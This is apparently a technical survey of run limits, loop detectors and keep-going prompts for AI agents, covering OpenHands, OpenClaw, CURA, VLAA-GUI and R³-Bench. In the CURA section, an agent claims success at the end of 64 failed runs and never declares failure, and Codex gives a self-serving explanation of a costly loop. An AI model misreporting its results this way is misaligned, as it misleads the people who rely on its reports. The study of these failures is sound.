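Step, token and time limits catch different kinds of stuck runs early. In the CompCert run, the environment ended each command after 120 seconds, so the 163 commands would have taken nearly five and a half hours if every one timed out. At that rate, a 30-minute limit would have ended the run after about 15 commands. A token limit would have let it go on much longer, because a timeout message adds little text. A step limit works better for an agent that repeats a fast command. A time limit can also end a run that only needs to wait. For example, the 20-minute limit in Agent-Zero would have ended the run of the neuroscience agent whose terminal hung for 82 minutes.

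A limit on turns does not determine the number of tool calls, since many models can request several in one turn. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 ten turns for each of 100 questions from BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions with hard-to-find answers. The agent answered 44% correctly with one tool call per turn and 56% with eight.

An agent can exceed its spending limit. In *When the docs fall short*, LinuxJedi describes setting a one-cent limit in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asking for an essay on bees. The program returned a budget error after spending about eight cents. The harness presumably could calculate the cost of the reply only after the model had written it.

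### Why long runs cost so much

The model rereads the record of the run at every turn, so the cost rises much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds d tokens, the model reads about t × d tokens at turn t, and the total after n turns is

d + 2d + … + nd = d × n(n + 1) / 2

The table assumes 500 tokens per turn (d = 500) and leaves out the fixed instructions and the price of the model's output. Its last row has the same number of turns as the POV-Ray run.

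| Turns | Context at the last turn | Total input read | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15,000 tokens | 0.23 million | 0.04 million |
| 100 | 50,000 tokens | 2.5 million | 0.30 million |
| 357 | 178,500 tokens | 32 million | 3.4 million |

The 357-turn run is 12 times as long as the 30-turn run but uses 137 times as many input tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, its input would cost $64, compared with 47 cents for the shorter run.

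With caching, the provider can reuse its earlier processing when a new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, and charge less for the copied part. The last column shows the cost if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. This brings the longest run down to about $7, but the cost still grows almost with the square of the number of turns.

Summarising the context slows the growth in the total number of tokens the model reads. If the harness replaces the record with a 2,000-token summary each time it reaches 20,000 tokens, the model reads about 4 million tokens in 357 turns, including those it reads to write the summaries. From then on, the total grows in proportion to the number of turns. Each summary also interrupts caching, because the new context no longer matches the old one. If a summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent has less reason to avoid repeating it.

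Removing old text saves less money when the provider already charges little for cached text. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared a search agent that kept all its tool results with one that kept only the latest. Discarding the older results cut cached tokens per question from 918,000 to 393,000, but the cost fell only from about $1.20 to $1.10. Accuracy was almost the same, at 24.3% and 24.6%.

All of these measures make a stuck run cheaper per turn, and so also allow it to last longer on the same spending limit.

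### A loop without a limit

*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, gives a first-hand account of such a bill. A software fault had erased Albergotti's Codex chats, and after reinstalling the program he asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent reviewed the same data over and over. It ran on a computer at home while he spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection and didn't check on it.

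His account automatically bought another $5 of credit whenever the balance ran low, on some days more than 20 times. He had never limited these purchases, and they came to just under $500, which OpenAI did not refund. Without them, the run would have ended when the first credit ran out. Codex's later explanation was that the agent had taken the project's prompt "too literally", but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Albergotti does not report what the agent was still trying to do.

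Several widely used harnesses also leave it to the user to set a limit:

| Harness | Limits the user can set | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, non-interactive mode | Turns, dollars | No turn limit |
| Gemini CLI | Turns per session | Unlimited |
| Docker's agent software | Dollars, tokens, working time | No limit |

The Claude Code entry comes from a copy of Anthropic's *CLI reference*, and the Gemini CLI default comes from Google's *Gemini CLI settings*. When an interactive session reaches the limit in a program derived from Gemini CLI, it displays a message and stops sending requests to the model, and the user has to start a new session, according to the program's *session management* page. Smaller personal agents such as Nanobot are stricter.

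Having no default limit makes sense for a harness that handles both two-minute edits and overnight jobs, since any fixed number would be wrong for one of them. An interactive user can also stop a run by hand. Someone who starts a long run and leaves can't do that, so they have to choose a limit themselves.

### Higher limits on solvable and stuck tasks

A limit that is too low cuts off runs that were going well. Dragic and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts and data tables. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash with limits of 10 to 50 tool calls. On a set of 148 questions, 62 runs reached the limit before the agent answered on its own when the limit was 10, compared with 3 when it was 30. On a larger set of 258, the number fell from 118 to 11. Accuracy rose sharply between limits of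 10 and 30 but did not measurably improve above 30, since the agent by then needed only 11 to 13 turns on average.

The results also show that a forced answer can be useful. At 10 calls, accuracy on the larger set was 63.6%, or 164 correct answers. The agent gave only 140 answers without being forced to, so at least 24 of the correct ones came from runs that had reached the limit.

Lin and colleagues found a similar plateau on BrowseComp. GPT-5 made one tool call per turn and had to answer when it reached the limit.

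| Turn limit | Correct answers | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 9.7 |
| 25 | 55% | 20.3 |
| 50 | 60% | 31.9 |
| 100 | 66% | 45.7 |
| 150 | 70% | 49.8 |
| 300 | 67% | 54.7 |

With 100 questions, the drop at the end could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the last 150 turns helped. In *EpiBench*, success also improved when the limit rose from 5 to 10 steps and hardly changed from 10 to 15. Dong and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures came mostly from problems that extra steps don't fix, such as matching the wrong pieces of evidence.

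These tests contain questions with known answers. Dragic and colleagues even made sure of it by running a database query first and then having a model write a question to fit the result. In ordinary use some tasks are impossible, and a higher limit then has another effect. Take the earlier example for the stopping rule, in which 80 of 100 tasks are solvable and each attempt at a solvable task has a 20% chance of success. If the agent never gives up and only a cap stops it, the expected results are:

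| Cap on attempts per task | Tasks solved | Attempts on solvable tasks | Attempts on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 269 | 100 |
| 10 | 71 | 357 | 200 |
| 20 | 79 | 395 | 400 |
| 40 | 80 | 400 | 800 |

Doubling the cap from 20 to 40 solves about one more task and adds about 405 attempts, 400 of them on impossible tasks. If all the attempts stay in the context, later ones also use more tokens than earlier ones. A cap can't avoid this trade-off because it applies equally to solvable and impossible tasks. To end only the impossible ones sooner, the harness or the agent has to use evidence from the run, such as repetition or an informative error message.

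The plateau on solvable tasks is still a sensible guide for setting a cap. In the bicycle-factory tests, a limit of about 30 calls would have affected few productive runs and ended a loop long before it reached hundreds of turns. That number applies to that agent and those questions, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement for other agents or tasks.

### Budget Tracker

Budget Tracker adds two things to an agent's context. The opening instructions describe how to behave at different budget levels, and after each tool result the harness adds the number of calls used and remaining. For a search agent, the guidance is:

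- With at least 70% of the budget left, send three to five different queries at once and open up to three pages.
- Between 30% and 70%, send two or three more precise queries and open one or two pages.
- Between 10% and 30%, send one focused query and open at most one page.
- Below 10%, make one more cheap call only if it is essential. If the agent is still uncertain and has no calls left, it should answer "None".

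Liu, Wang and colleagues compared agents with and without the tracker under the same limits. The software bugs in the table come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks.

| Task and model | Limit on tool calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
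| Retail customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Retail customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software bugs, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software bugs, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On BrowseComp, an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool did as well as one with no tracker and a limit of 100, and it cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to better choices, such as opening relevant pages instead of sending more searches. The large gain on software bugs at a limit of 50 may have a simpler cause. Some agents without the tracker may have run out of calls before submitting a repair, not knowing they were near the limit. These agents used 46 calls on average, so many of them must have been at or near it.

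The tracker also counteracts premature stops by showing the agent how much budget remains. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 14 searches per BrowseComp question whether the limit was 30 or 100. It often stopped with most of its budget left because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. Encouraging the agent to continue would be a disadvantage on an impossible question, but the accuracy scores can't show this because the questions have known answers and "None" earns no credit.

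Liu, Wang and colleagues go further in this direction with BATS, a harness that adds planning and checks each proposed answer. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%, but the cost per question rose from about 10 cents to $1.10. The checking model's prompt includes a statement that an answer probably exists. The model can accept the proposed answer, continue, or switch to another approach, but it can't report that the question is unanswerable. After an accepted answer, BATS starts a new attempt with whatever budget remains, and the model that picks the final answer is instructed never to choose "None". This is reasonable on BrowseComp, but on a stuck task BATS would use its whole budget and then discard "None", the most honest result.

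### One budget for several problems

When several problems share a budget, each attempt at one leaves less for the others. An agent that persists on one problem can therefore solve fewer overall, even if someone has already paid for the whole budget. In the stopping rule, the cost c of an attempt would have to include the successes that the same calls could have brought on other problems.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models divide such a budget. Each test contained six problems: three easy, two medium and one hard, with difficulty measured by how much text reference models wrote to solve them. The benchmark had 50 tests each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. The researchers first let each model work without a budget, then gave it 20% or 80% of the amount it had used. In the version with tools, the budget was a number of actions, and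 the agent could see how many remained. When none remained, the harness blocked further work but still let the agent submit its answers.

For comparison, the researchers ran each problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the results to calculate which split of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. The table shows the average number of correct answers, out of six, in the programming tests with tools.

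| Model | 20% budget: actual | 20% budget: best division | 80% budget: actual | 80% budget: best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

Across all subjects and settings, the best division of the budget beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. This result overstates what an agent could achieve, because it uses hindsight and favours problems on which the model got lucky in the separate runs. A simpler comparison, an equal split, did better than three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers) with the 80% budget and no tools. This comparison also favours the split, because it counts a problem as solved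 if any successful separate run fitted into a sixth of the budget.

Wang, Ma and colleagues looked at why agents working with tools failed to solve problems that the best division of the budget included. With the 20% budget, the most common reason for four of the six models was that the agent had spent the budget on other problems. This accounted for 95% of the misses for Hy-3, 66% for GPT-5.5, 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 42% for GLM-5.2. With the 80% budget, the most common reason for four models was that the agent stopped after partial progress, which accounted for 67% of the misses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 55% for GPT-5.5, and 38% each for GLM-5.2 and Hy-3. These were largely premature stops, since each model had solved such problems in separate runs. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Hy-3 showed both patterns, so the same model can spend too much on some problems when the budget is tight and give up too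 early when it is looser.

The researchers corrected some of this by requiring three models with the 20% budget to attempt every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. In programming, all three improved, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro rising from 2.60 to 4.10 correct answers. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 and Hy-3 did slightly worse, and in abstract puzzles Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang, Ma and colleagues think the rule works in programming because a compiler and a few tests quickly show which problems are worth more of the budget, while a short attempt at a mathematics problem or a puzzle reveals much less.

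## Detecting a loop during a run and breaking it

A loop detector can end a stuck run before its budget is spent because it responds to repetition in the run. Most deployed detectors count identical tool calls. They differ in whether they also compare results and in what the harness does after an alarm.

### Detectors in open-source harnesses

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a stuck detector that is on by default. It looks for five patterns in everything since the last user message. In pseudocode:

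```
function check(history since the last user message):
    pairs = each action with its result, oldest first

    if the last 4 pairs are identical:
        return "same action, same result"
    if the last 3 actions are identical and all gave errors:
        return "same action, repeated errors"
    if the agent sent 3 messages in a row without acting:
        return "monologue"
    if the last 6 pairs alternate A, B, A, B, A, B:
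        return "alternating actions"
    if errors about a full context window keep recurring:
        return "context errors"
    return "not stuck"
```

(The documentation gives the threshold for alternation as six "cycles", here read as six pairs.) After an alarm, the harness can halt the run.

This detector treats two actions as identical only if the tool, the content and the agent's written thought all match. An agent that repeats a command but rewords its reason each time can therefore escape detection. Model F in the joint evaluation might often have evaded it, since it repeated its calls more often than its reasoning.

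The personal agent OpenClaw uses a simpler rule, described in its *Tool-loop detection*. It compares only the tool's name and arguments with those of the previous call. At the third identical call in a row, the harness adds a note to the result telling the model to change its approach. At the twentieth, it refuses the call, stops, and reports the repeated tool to the user. A different call or a new user message resets the count. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the harness compares only the name, so changing the arguments doesn't reset the count.

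Other harnesses use different windows and responses. The coding agent Crush reports a loop when the same tool-call signature occurs more than five times in the last ten steps (*loop_detection.go*). OpenCode, another coding agent, can ask the user for approval after three identical calls in a row. According to comments in *loop_guard.rs*, a source file from a separate harness called koda_core, Gemini CLI tells the model to take a step back and stops the run only if it detects a loop again. According to the same comments, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection.

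Any of these rules would have detected the loop in the POV-Ray run early. The agent issued its `curl` command almost every turn from the start, so OpenClaw's rule would have stopped it after about 20 turns instead of 357.

### False alarms and missed loops

Suppose an agent starts a 30-minute build and checks its status once a minute with the same command, which returns "running" each time. The OpenHands rule reports a loop at the fourth check, although the agent is right to wait.

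Comparing results helps if the replies change, for example from "40% done" to "45% done". An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* blocked a repeated call only if the outcomes were also identical, ignoring details such as process numbers and running times. It also had separate detectors for polling and for alternating calls, but the main detectors were off by default. The current version is on by default and ignores results, but exempts certain actions that are meant to repeat, such as waiting or checking on a background process. If the agent checks the build with an ordinary shell command, the exemption may not apply, and the harness would stop it at the twentieth check. The exemption also means that an agent can wait indefinitely for a process that has already crashed.

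A demonstration in the OpenHands documentation happens to show another false alarm. The user tells the agent to run the same `ls` command five times. After the fourth, the detector reports that the agent is stuck, although the agent is following its instructions.

Users of Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, have reported similar errors. In the support thread *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the detector had cut off an answer containing a long internet address in binary, apparently because the address included a run of zeros. According to a reply in *Too aggressive loop detection*, false alarms are a known issue, especially when the agent uses a browser. In *How to disable loop detection?*, the agent was playing a puzzle game from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where pressing the same key several times can be a normal way to move. These reports don't show how often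 false alarms happen.

Missed loops are harder to prevent. In the CompCert run, each new wait time would have restarted the count. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, also resets its count when the inputs change, so it would miss an agent that keeps rewording the same web search. The agent in *CLI-Universe* that explored chess notation with one small script after another would also have gone unnoticed.

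A detector can look for an unchanged environment instead. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAA-GUI*, describe one for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, with three tiers:

1. If the agent performs the same action twice and the screen doesn't visibly change, it has to switch to another way of doing it, for example from clicking a menu to typing a command.
2. If the same screen occurs three times in a row, the agent has to change its strategy.
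3. A separate model call reviews the recent steps. If it finds them unproductive, the harness forbids the repeated action on the next step.

The second tier catches varied actions that have no visible effect, but it would also interrupt an agent watching a slow installation. The third can in principle catch wandering, but it requires an extra model call after every action.

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) reduces the compute needed by checking for loops in two stages. A rule that takes little compute first looks for repeated actions, and the harness asks the model whether it is stuck only if the rule finds some. The second stage can cancel false alarms, but it can't find loops that the first stage missed.

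### CURA

In *CURA* (short for Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents), Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) use a wider set of signals and put a statistical limit on false alarms. They monitored an agent running on Qwen3.7-Plus through 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on an Ubuntu desktop. The agent completed 290 tasks and failed 71. Once it had started a task, its own reports were nearly useless as a warning. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed runs and never used its command for declaring failure, even though its reasoning in some runs included remarks such as "I've been going in circles." A separate check before the work began had refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks without rejecting any feasible one.

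At every step, CURA combines six measurements into a risk score Sₜ:

- how often recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are compared with successful runs
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction learned from successful runs
- the number of tokens the model wrote
- how the agent's visits are spread over different screens
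- how new the current screen is.

A single bad step means little, so CURA accumulates the scores with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5), with W₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. If the first five scores are −0.5, 1.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 2.5, W goes through 0, 1.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 3.0. Ordinary steps lower W, but never below zero, so a long stretch of them at the start doesn't delay a later alarm. Kumar and colleagues used a threshold of 16.97 in one setting, which a run that scored 1.5 at every step would reach after 17 steps.

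The guarantee comes from how they choose this threshold. They need only successful runs, some to establish what is normal and a separate group to test thresholds, starting with the highest. A threshold passes if it causes so few false alarms that there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few if the true rate were above the chosen limit. For example, with a limit of 10%, a threshold passes if none of 29 successful runs sets off the alarm, because the chance of that would be at most about 4.7% (0.9²⁹) if the true rate were 10% or more. They lower the threshold until one fails and keep the last that passed. They can then be 95% confident that the share of successful runs that set off the alarm is within the limit.

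| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures detected | Median steps from alarm to end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The limit applies to successful runs and doesn't restrict the share of alarms that are wrong. At the 10% limit, the percentages correspond to about 30 detected failures and 19 false alarms. At the 20% limit, they correspond to about 43 detected failures and 46 false alarms, so more than half of the alarms are wrong even though the guarantee holds.

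The guarantee also depends on the agent and its tasks staying the same. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. The guarantee doesn't ensure that CURA will detect any particular failure, either. CURA found 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on media-player or document tasks, where the agent typically made a quick mistake and confidently reported success.

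Much of the signal comes from failing runs being longer. Kumar and colleagues calibrated a plain step limit in the same way, and at the 10% limit it caught 34% of failures, compared with 41% for CURA on fresh data. With 71 failures, that is a difference of about five runs. CURA's advantage was somewhat larger at the 20% limit (56% against 47%), but at the 5% limit it performed about as well as a count of written tokens. CURA also detects failure in general, and it could not reliably distinguish failures that a better plan would fix from those it wouldn't.

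### Falling entropy as an early warning

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, propose entropy as a signal that could warn of a loop before it begins. Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token. It is 0.69 nats if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if one has a 99% probability and the other 1%. In their runs, the entropy of the agent's actions drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before repetition began. They compare the entropy of the latest actions with that of actions from runs without loops, using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than in the other.

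A gradual fall in entropy would fit Gumaan's finding that each repetition makes another more likely. But the claim that this fall reliably warns of a loop comes from an informal research note and is preliminary. Entropy may also fall because the model is doing routine work well. Kumar and colleagues found that token probabilities did not help predict failed runs once run length was taken into account. They studied failure on desktop tasks, not the start of loops in a terminal, so their result doesn't refute the claim, but it is a reason to test the signal on other agents while accounting for run length.

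### Responses to an alarm

Stopping the run is the simplest response. Kumar and colleagues calculated its effect with a threshold tuned to a 10% false-alarm rate on their recorded runs. Stopping at the alarm would have saved 27% of all steps but lowered the share of completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, a loss of about 29 tasks. It would also have cut short about 35 failures, at least 28 of which ended with a false claim of success. That tradeoff might be worthwhile when a false report does enough harm, such as when an unattended agent changes customer records.

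A warning is a milder intervention, but it may not change anything. Lee and Choi tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model small enough to run locally, on OSWorld tasks and added a written reflection to its context whenever it was looping. The model still repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of the runs still failed. In one example, the agent kept trying to turn on a switch, and the reflection only restated the instruction to turn it on. OpenClaw publishes no figures for the note it adds at the third call, so it is unclear how much better larger models respond.

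In CANDID, Lee and Choi's alternative, the harness responds to a detected loop by sampling four possible next actions from the model, discarding those that match the loop, and letting the model pick from the rest. If none remain, the harness uses the original action. In a typical case, the model had been pressing Ctrl+V with an empty clipboard, and another sampled action was to type the web address directly. All four samples differed in 47.7% of loops and were identical in only 8.4%, so a different action was often available.

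With this loop recovery, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 34.8% of tasks within 50 steps, up from 32.8%, and the gain was similar with a limit of 100 steps. The larger Qwen model gained three to four points, but it also had a second safeguard against declaring success too early. The small gains suggest that most looping runs had other problems. Choosing among whole actions is less crude than Gumaan's decoding ban, which led the model to produce altered versions of the same faulty call.

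For stronger models, breaking loops seems to reduce wasted steps more than it raises success rates. Removing the loop detector from VLAA-GUI lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on OSWorld from 71.67% to 71.63%, a smaller drop than failing one more task would cause. Han and colleagues report that the detector nearly halved wasted steps for models prone to looping, such as Gemini 3 Flash. Adding it to another agent, CoAct-1, raised the success rate by 0.93 points. Reducing wasted steps is still useful, especially on tasks that nobody could complete.

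A harness can also change the context or the sampling. Duan and colleagues tested a summary of the history and a temporary increase in temperature:

| Model | Loop rate without intervention | Higher temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

They prefer summaries because summaries better preserved the accuracy of strong models. This is plausible because Model E scored lower at a higher temperature. The figures are preliminary, as are those for the entropy signal.

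Bringing in a stronger model has the largest reported effect. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with CURA. When its alarm went off, Claude Opus 5 inspected the plan, the recent steps and the screen, and either added a short correction or ordered a new plan, at most twice per run. Opus 5 intervened in 38 runs, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Having Opus 5 do the planning from the start on all 70 tasks also produced 23 successes, but used the stronger model in about twice as many runs.

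Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without help, and Kumar and colleagues say chance could explain 13 of the successes in each group. CURA had also falsely flagged 46 of the agent's 290 original successes. When they reran those 46 tasks with the supervisor on call, 8 failed, either by chance or because of the supervisor's corrections. The net gain was 15 tasks, from 290 to 305.

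The remaining response is to hand the run to a person, as OpenCode does with its approval request. This works well for a false alarm, because the user can let the build check continue. There appear to be no published measurements of how often a person rescues a run at this point, or of how often users approve another useless repetition.

### When the checker and the repairer both make mistakes

Some harnesses create a repeating cycle on purpose. A verifier checks an answer, and if it rejects the answer, a repairer rewrites it and the verifier checks again. Both are usually language models, so the verifier may reject a correct answer and the repairer may then spoil it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe such a cycle with four error and repair rates:

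- ρ₀, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer
- ρ₁, the chance that it rejects a correct answer
- α, the chance that a repair makes a wrong answer correct
- β, the chance that a repair makes a correct answer wrong.

If the current answer is correct with probability b, one more repair changes that probability by

G = (1 − b)α − bβ

The first term is the expected gain from fixing a wrong answer, and the second is the expected loss from breaking a correct one. G is positive only while b is below α / (α + β), so the harness should stop repairing once b reaches that value.

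Suppose the repairer fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of correct ones, so the stopping point is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The first answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the verifier accepts the first answer, b rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.80 by Bayes' rule. This is above the stopping point, so the harness should stop. If the verifier rejects it, b falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.30, and a repair is worthwhile. After the repair, b is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the verifier checks again.

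Wu and colleagues call this rule VRR-Stop. It estimates ρ₀ and ρ₁ from repeated checks of the same answers, and α and β from up to 300 labelled repairs. They allowed at most five repairs, with eight verifier votes on each version. In their stress tests, they deliberately disrupted the cycle, for example with a mismatched prompt. The table shows the share of correct final answers in mathematics.

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
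|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen-3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The main result is in the second row, where the rule scored 60.6 points higher than five forced repairs. Most of this gain comes from avoiding the damage those repairs did, since the rule's 2.2-point advantage over no repair could be chance. In the favourable setting, the rule stopped slightly too soon.

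In the Llama setting, the verifier was almost as likely to accept a wrong answer as a correct one. Its discrimination, J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, was only 0.03, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the votes carry no information. VRR-Stop could not estimate b reliably and kept changing correct answers to wrong ones. VRR-Guard, a fallback for such cases, works without estimates of the error rates. It keeps the current answer unless a new one receives at least five more of the eight votes.

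If repairs never work on a stuck task (α = 0), the rule correctly sets the stopping point to zero and ends the cycle at once. But the harness then submits the current answer even if b is very low. It could instead use the same estimate to report that it has no working solution.

### Loops written into the program

Some runs continue because of the harness's own code. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the context and calls the model again, with no limit on retries. If the model keeps returning empty replies, the program keeps running and the context grows with each retry.

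Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this an infinite agentic loop: a cycle in the program that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. They built IAL-Scan to find such cycles by static analysis, meaning that it examines the code without running it. The scanner works in five steps:

1. It reads a project's Python code and translates it into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, saved messages, exits and limits. This covers eight agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses.
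2. It connects these elements in a graph that shows which can lead to which, including connections the framework makes out of sight, such as the return of a tool's result to the model.
3. It searches the graph for cycles, as groups of elements that can all reach one another or an element that leads back to itself.
4. It keeps cycles that an agent can enter and that include an expensive call or growing stored data, and checks whether a limit covers the entire cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. Nor does a turn limit on an inner agent if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.
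5. GPT-5.5 reviews the remaining candidates and removes those that look harmless.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 GitHub projects. The static steps produced 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms had limits that were hard to find, such as a default setting in the framework.

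Of the 68 cases, 17 were unlimited retries, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The loop could run up charges for model use in 65 cases, tie up the model service in 65, overflow the context in 19, and exhaust an outside tool's request quota in 5. The researchers confirmed the cases by reading the code, so these consequences are inferred rather than observed. A malicious user could try to cause them with an input that keeps producing errors.

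The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, and this share is a minimum estimate. Other tools found seven cases that IAL-Scan had missed, and when Hou and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.5 review on the same candidates, it missed up to 8 of the 68. The scanner also leaves out loops in which the program is sound but the model makes no progress.

A detector that counts the agent's tool calls may not catch these loops. In the project bisheng, the loop is inside the function that calls the model, and it repeats for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches. Outside that function, this registers as one unfinished call, so a turn limit there would not stop it, though a time limit could still end the run. In LiteRAG, the program prompts the model for a plan until it can read the reply. It discards the error after each failure instead of passing it to the model, so even a capable model may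 repeat the same formatting mistake. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply a default budget to the whole loop, and that developers put a cap and a timeout on every retry.

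## Instructions and harnesses that keep the agent going

Limits and loop detectors end runs that go on too long, but agents can also stop too early, handing back half-finished work and waiting for someone to tell them to continue. To prevent this, developers write keep-going instructions, which tell the agent not to stop until the task is complete, and build harnesses that send the agent back to work whenever it stops.

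### Keep-going instructions in OpenAI's guides

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends three reminders for agent prompts. One tells the agent to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", another to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and an optional third to plan before every tool call. OpenAI credits the three together with raising GPT-4.1's internal score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. It doesn't report how much of this came from the keep-going instruction, or whether the figure is in percentage points or a relative gain. Explicit planning on its own raised the success rate by 4%.

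The full prompt for that benchmark is more forceful, telling the agent never to end its turn without having solved the problem and that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. This is reasonable on SWE-bench, where every bug has a known fix and an agent gets no credit for stopping and admitting it failed. A developer who copies the prompt into a product gives the agent the same assurance about tasks that may be impossible.

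OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, also from 2025, has a stronger version: "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". It also tells the agent not to ask a person to confirm its assumptions. An agent that obeys will guess when it needs a decision that only the user can make. The guide also advises developers to state when the agent should stop, and to make it more likely to ask before a payment or a deletion than before a search. The company behind the Cursor editor found that a prompt demanding thoroughness, which had helped older models, made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks. Instructions that keep one model from stopping too early can therefore make its successor do needless work.

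According to OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to continue. For developers who want a more autonomous agent, OpenAI suggests telling it to persist until it has achieved the user's goal, with an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible actions. The guide gives no measurements of how this prompt affects the agent on solvable or impossible tasks.

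Another suggested prompt gives the user's instructions priority over the guidelines in a skill, a file of instructions for a particular type of work. This can prevent needless pauses when a skill is badly written. But an agent might also put the user's instructions above other documents, including ones with rules the user has no authority to lift.

### When persistence is most of the job

Some tasks reward an agent for continuing long after its first working result. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, tested 17 models on 36 tasks of this type. The agent receives a program or a training procedure that works but performs poorly, and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. On tasks about speed, the score is

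s = ½ × log(m_B / m) / log(m_B / m_R)

where m is the agent's running time, m_B the starting program's and m_R that of a solution by a human expert. Matching the expert earns 0.5, and the maximum is 1. In one task, the starting program took 750 milliseconds and the expert's took 100. Every halving of the running time then adds 0.17 to the score, so an agent benefits from continuing as long as it can find another improvement.

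Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time on this task to 18 milliseconds by changing and measuring its work over 44 rounds in about 40 minutes. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and stopped soon afterwards. The average scores over all tasks were 0.68 for Opus 4.6, 0.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.36 for GPT-5.4 and 0.35 for Grok 4.20. Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence in testing, editing and using the results predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. They attribute the low scores of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 mainly to stopping early.

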